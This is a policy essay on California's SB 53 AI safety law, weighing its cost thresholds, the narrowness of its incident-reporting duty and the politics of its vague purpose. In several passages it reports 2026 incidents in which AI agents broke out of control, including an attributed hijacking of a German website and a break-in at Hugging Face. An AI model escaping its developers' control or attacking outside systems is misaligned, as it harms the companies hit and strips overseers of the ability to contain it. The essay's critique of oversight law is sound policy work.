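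But critics can make the opposite mistake by weighing a duty against only the smallest harm that triggers it, when most of the expected harm may lie far above that threshold. Suppose safeguards cost the industry $2 billion a year. Without them, there is a 10 per cent chance each year of a $1 billion disaster and a 0.5 per cent chance of a $500 billion one, and the safeguards would prevent both. Someone who reads "$1 billion" in the statute and counts only the smaller disaster will find an average benefit of $100 million a year, and conclude that the rule costs 20 times what it saves. Counting both disasters, the average benefit is $2.6 billion a year, so the rule is worth having.

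Duties can also be too light for the harm that supporters fear, and the evidence for this is better. In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed that developers should disclose whether they could still shut down a model in a critical incident. The committee stressed that this was "a disclosure requirement only", so a developer could have complied by admitting that it had no such ability. The enacted version of SB 53 omits even this requirement. That should alarm anyone who supported the bill to prevent a permanent loss of control, though someone who had in mind a very large theft might not notice the omission.

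Defenders of the light law usually reply that the alternative was no law, since Newsom had vetoed the heavier one. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* also describes disclosure as a way to build the "information infrastructure" that later policy will need. This is a good defence of light duties if the disclosures provide that information.

### Near misses that nobody has to report

In the summer of 2026, much of the information about AI incidents did not come through legally required reporting. Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-outs of their own soon after OpenAI did, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover those incidents either.

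From January 2027, the law requires the Office of Emergency Services to send legislators a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. On Snow's reading, the first summary could leave out the Hugging Face break-in, the best-known AI incident of the period. A legislator who relied on that summary to decide whether AI systems were escaping control would be badly misled.

In a fair answer to demands for wider reporting, a spokesperson for the state office told Mission Local that legislators never meant SB 53 to cover every security breach at an AI company. The theft of a payroll file from an AI laboratory, for example, has nothing to do with the dangers of its models, and many reports of such thefts could hide the important ones. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list how to sort incident information among the early choices that will shape how California handles AI risk for years.

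Still, the numbers so far look manageable, since a handful of officials could have read reports on all 79 of the other incidents that OpenAI has acknowledged. A better objection is that the state may have learned of the problem from OpenAI's confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. But those summaries concern assessments of risk, and a company could write an accurate one without describing a particular incident in which its agents got out.

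### False reassurance

Some descriptions of SB 53's reporting system were out of date after the bill was amended. In July 2025, the Assembly committee's staff wrote that the system would let the state track "severe or high-risk events" and deal with them promptly. They repeated this in September, although legislators had by then excluded many high-risk events by requiring that somebody be hurt. The AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* explained that governments need to hear about incidents so that they can intervene "before they escalate into catastrophic outcomes". A reader could easily have concluded that the state would learn of a serious loss of control before anyone was injured.

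The statute's findings encourage the same belief. Legislators declared that timely reports would let the government respond if models developed capabilities "that may pose a threat to the public". That phrase describes a danger, but most of the definitions that follow require damage. The public might not learn of even a reportable incident, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law.

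It is hard to show that anybody took fewer precautions because of the misunderstanding, which didn't last long. Legislators held a hearing within weeks of OpenAI's disclosure, and the attorney general opened an investigation without needing an SB 53 report. Newsom had feared that SB 1047 would create a false sense of security by covering only large models, so supporters of either bill can make the same criticism of the other bill. The misunderstanding would matter more if a company wanted to keep the next incident quiet.

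### Who was right about science fiction

Confusion about a law's purpose has damaged both sides' credibility. Wiener told Mission Local that opponents had called people like him "doomers" and dismissed the risks as science fiction. "It turns out we were right," he said, "and the critics were wrong." Most members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047 declined to comment or did not reply. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna said they had no regrets, and Khanna argued that federal regulation would be better.

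Wiener is right that SB 1047 dealt with AI systems that escape control and attack a company, and anyone who dismissed the whole bill as science fiction was wrong about that part. But the agents killed nobody and did much less than $500 million of damage, so the incident does not confirm the prediction of extinction in the committee's analysis. Supporters who cite it as proof of that prediction will be easy to rebut. And if nothing worse happens for several years, voters may conclude that the warnings about hacking were exaggerated too.

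Avoiding the subject of extinction also has risks. If a sponsor says that extinction is not the focus of a bill, opponents are likely to find the committee analysis that contradicts this. Experiments suggest that talk of extinction persuades few people, but they have not found that it reduces concern about other harms, so candour may do less damage than drafters fear. A sponsor could give opponents less to use by saying that some supporters of the bill fear extinction, others fear a large cyberattack, and its duties are worth having for either reason.

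### Fifty deaths as an allowance

A threshold of more than 50 casualties can look like permission to cause 50. Snow's statement that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" answered a legal question about reporting, but many people would hear it as an official opinion that the event was not serious. People also drop details when they repeat the numbers. The Assembly committee's September analysis describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause "more than 50 deaths", but the statute also counts serious injuries, so a reader of the analysis would think the law tolerates more harm than it does.

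This reading is mostly wrong about SB 53. The figure of 50 helps define which risks a company must plan for, and a precaution against an accident that would kill 60 people will usually also prevent one that would kill 40. A company must also report a loss of control that injures even one person. Victims of smaller accidents can still sue for negligence, and prosecutors can still bring charges, because SB 53 does not legalise anything.

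The danger is greater when drafters copy the number into a clause that serves a different purpose. Anthropic's 2026 draft used the same figures to decide when the government could block a model. There, the number does limit protection, since a model about to kill 40 people would not meet it. Drafters can avoid this by choosing a separate threshold for each clause. Federal workplace law does something similar. An employer must report a single work-related death within eight hours, but officials need more than a report before they can close a factory. A low threshold is reasonable for a duty that takes a few hours of paperwork, and a higher one for an order that could cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

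### The case for leaving the purpose vague

Politicians often have good reasons not to settle what a law is for. SB 53 had support from Anthropic, labour groups and people who feared extinction, and they might never have agreed on its purpose. According to Winshell, it passed the Assembly 57 to 7 and the Senate 29 to 8. Its passage gave legislators a law to amend, and Mowshowitz thinks AB 1 brings it "closer to what it should have been in the first place". He also reports that individual OpenAI employees support the new bill. If legislators had refused to vote for SB 53 until everyone agreed on its purpose, there might still be no published frameworks or reporting system to improve.

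This defence is persuasive about the value of a first law, but vagueness may not be why the law passed. SB 53 was more open than SB 1047 about loss of control, the danger that people associate with extinction. It dropped the duties that companies disliked most, which is probably why it passed. Its sponsors could have dropped the same duties and still been much clearer about which events should be reported to the state.

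Vagueness also works better when a law includes a way to settle open questions later. Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The statute does require the Department of Technology to recommend changes every year, starting by January 2027, but only to the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, which determine who must obey the law. The requirement doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which failed its first important test. Legislators can change that definition at any time, but only by passing a new bill. California bills normally take effect in the January after the governor signs them, so the gap could remain until 2028 unless legislators pass AB 1 as an urgency measure, which takes a two-thirds vote.

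Supporters of a law can disagree about why they want it and still define clearly what triggers a report. In August 2025, SB 53's supporters could have written down a few imaginary incidents and asked one another whether each should be reported. One might have been a model that escapes from a test and hacks another company without hurting anyone. Supporters who wanted an early warning would presumably have said yes, while those who wanted the narrowest possible law might have said no. The exercise would have taken an afternoon and exposed the disagreement a year before OpenAI's agents did. The bill might also have lost some supporters as a result, and nobody knows whether it could have passed without them.
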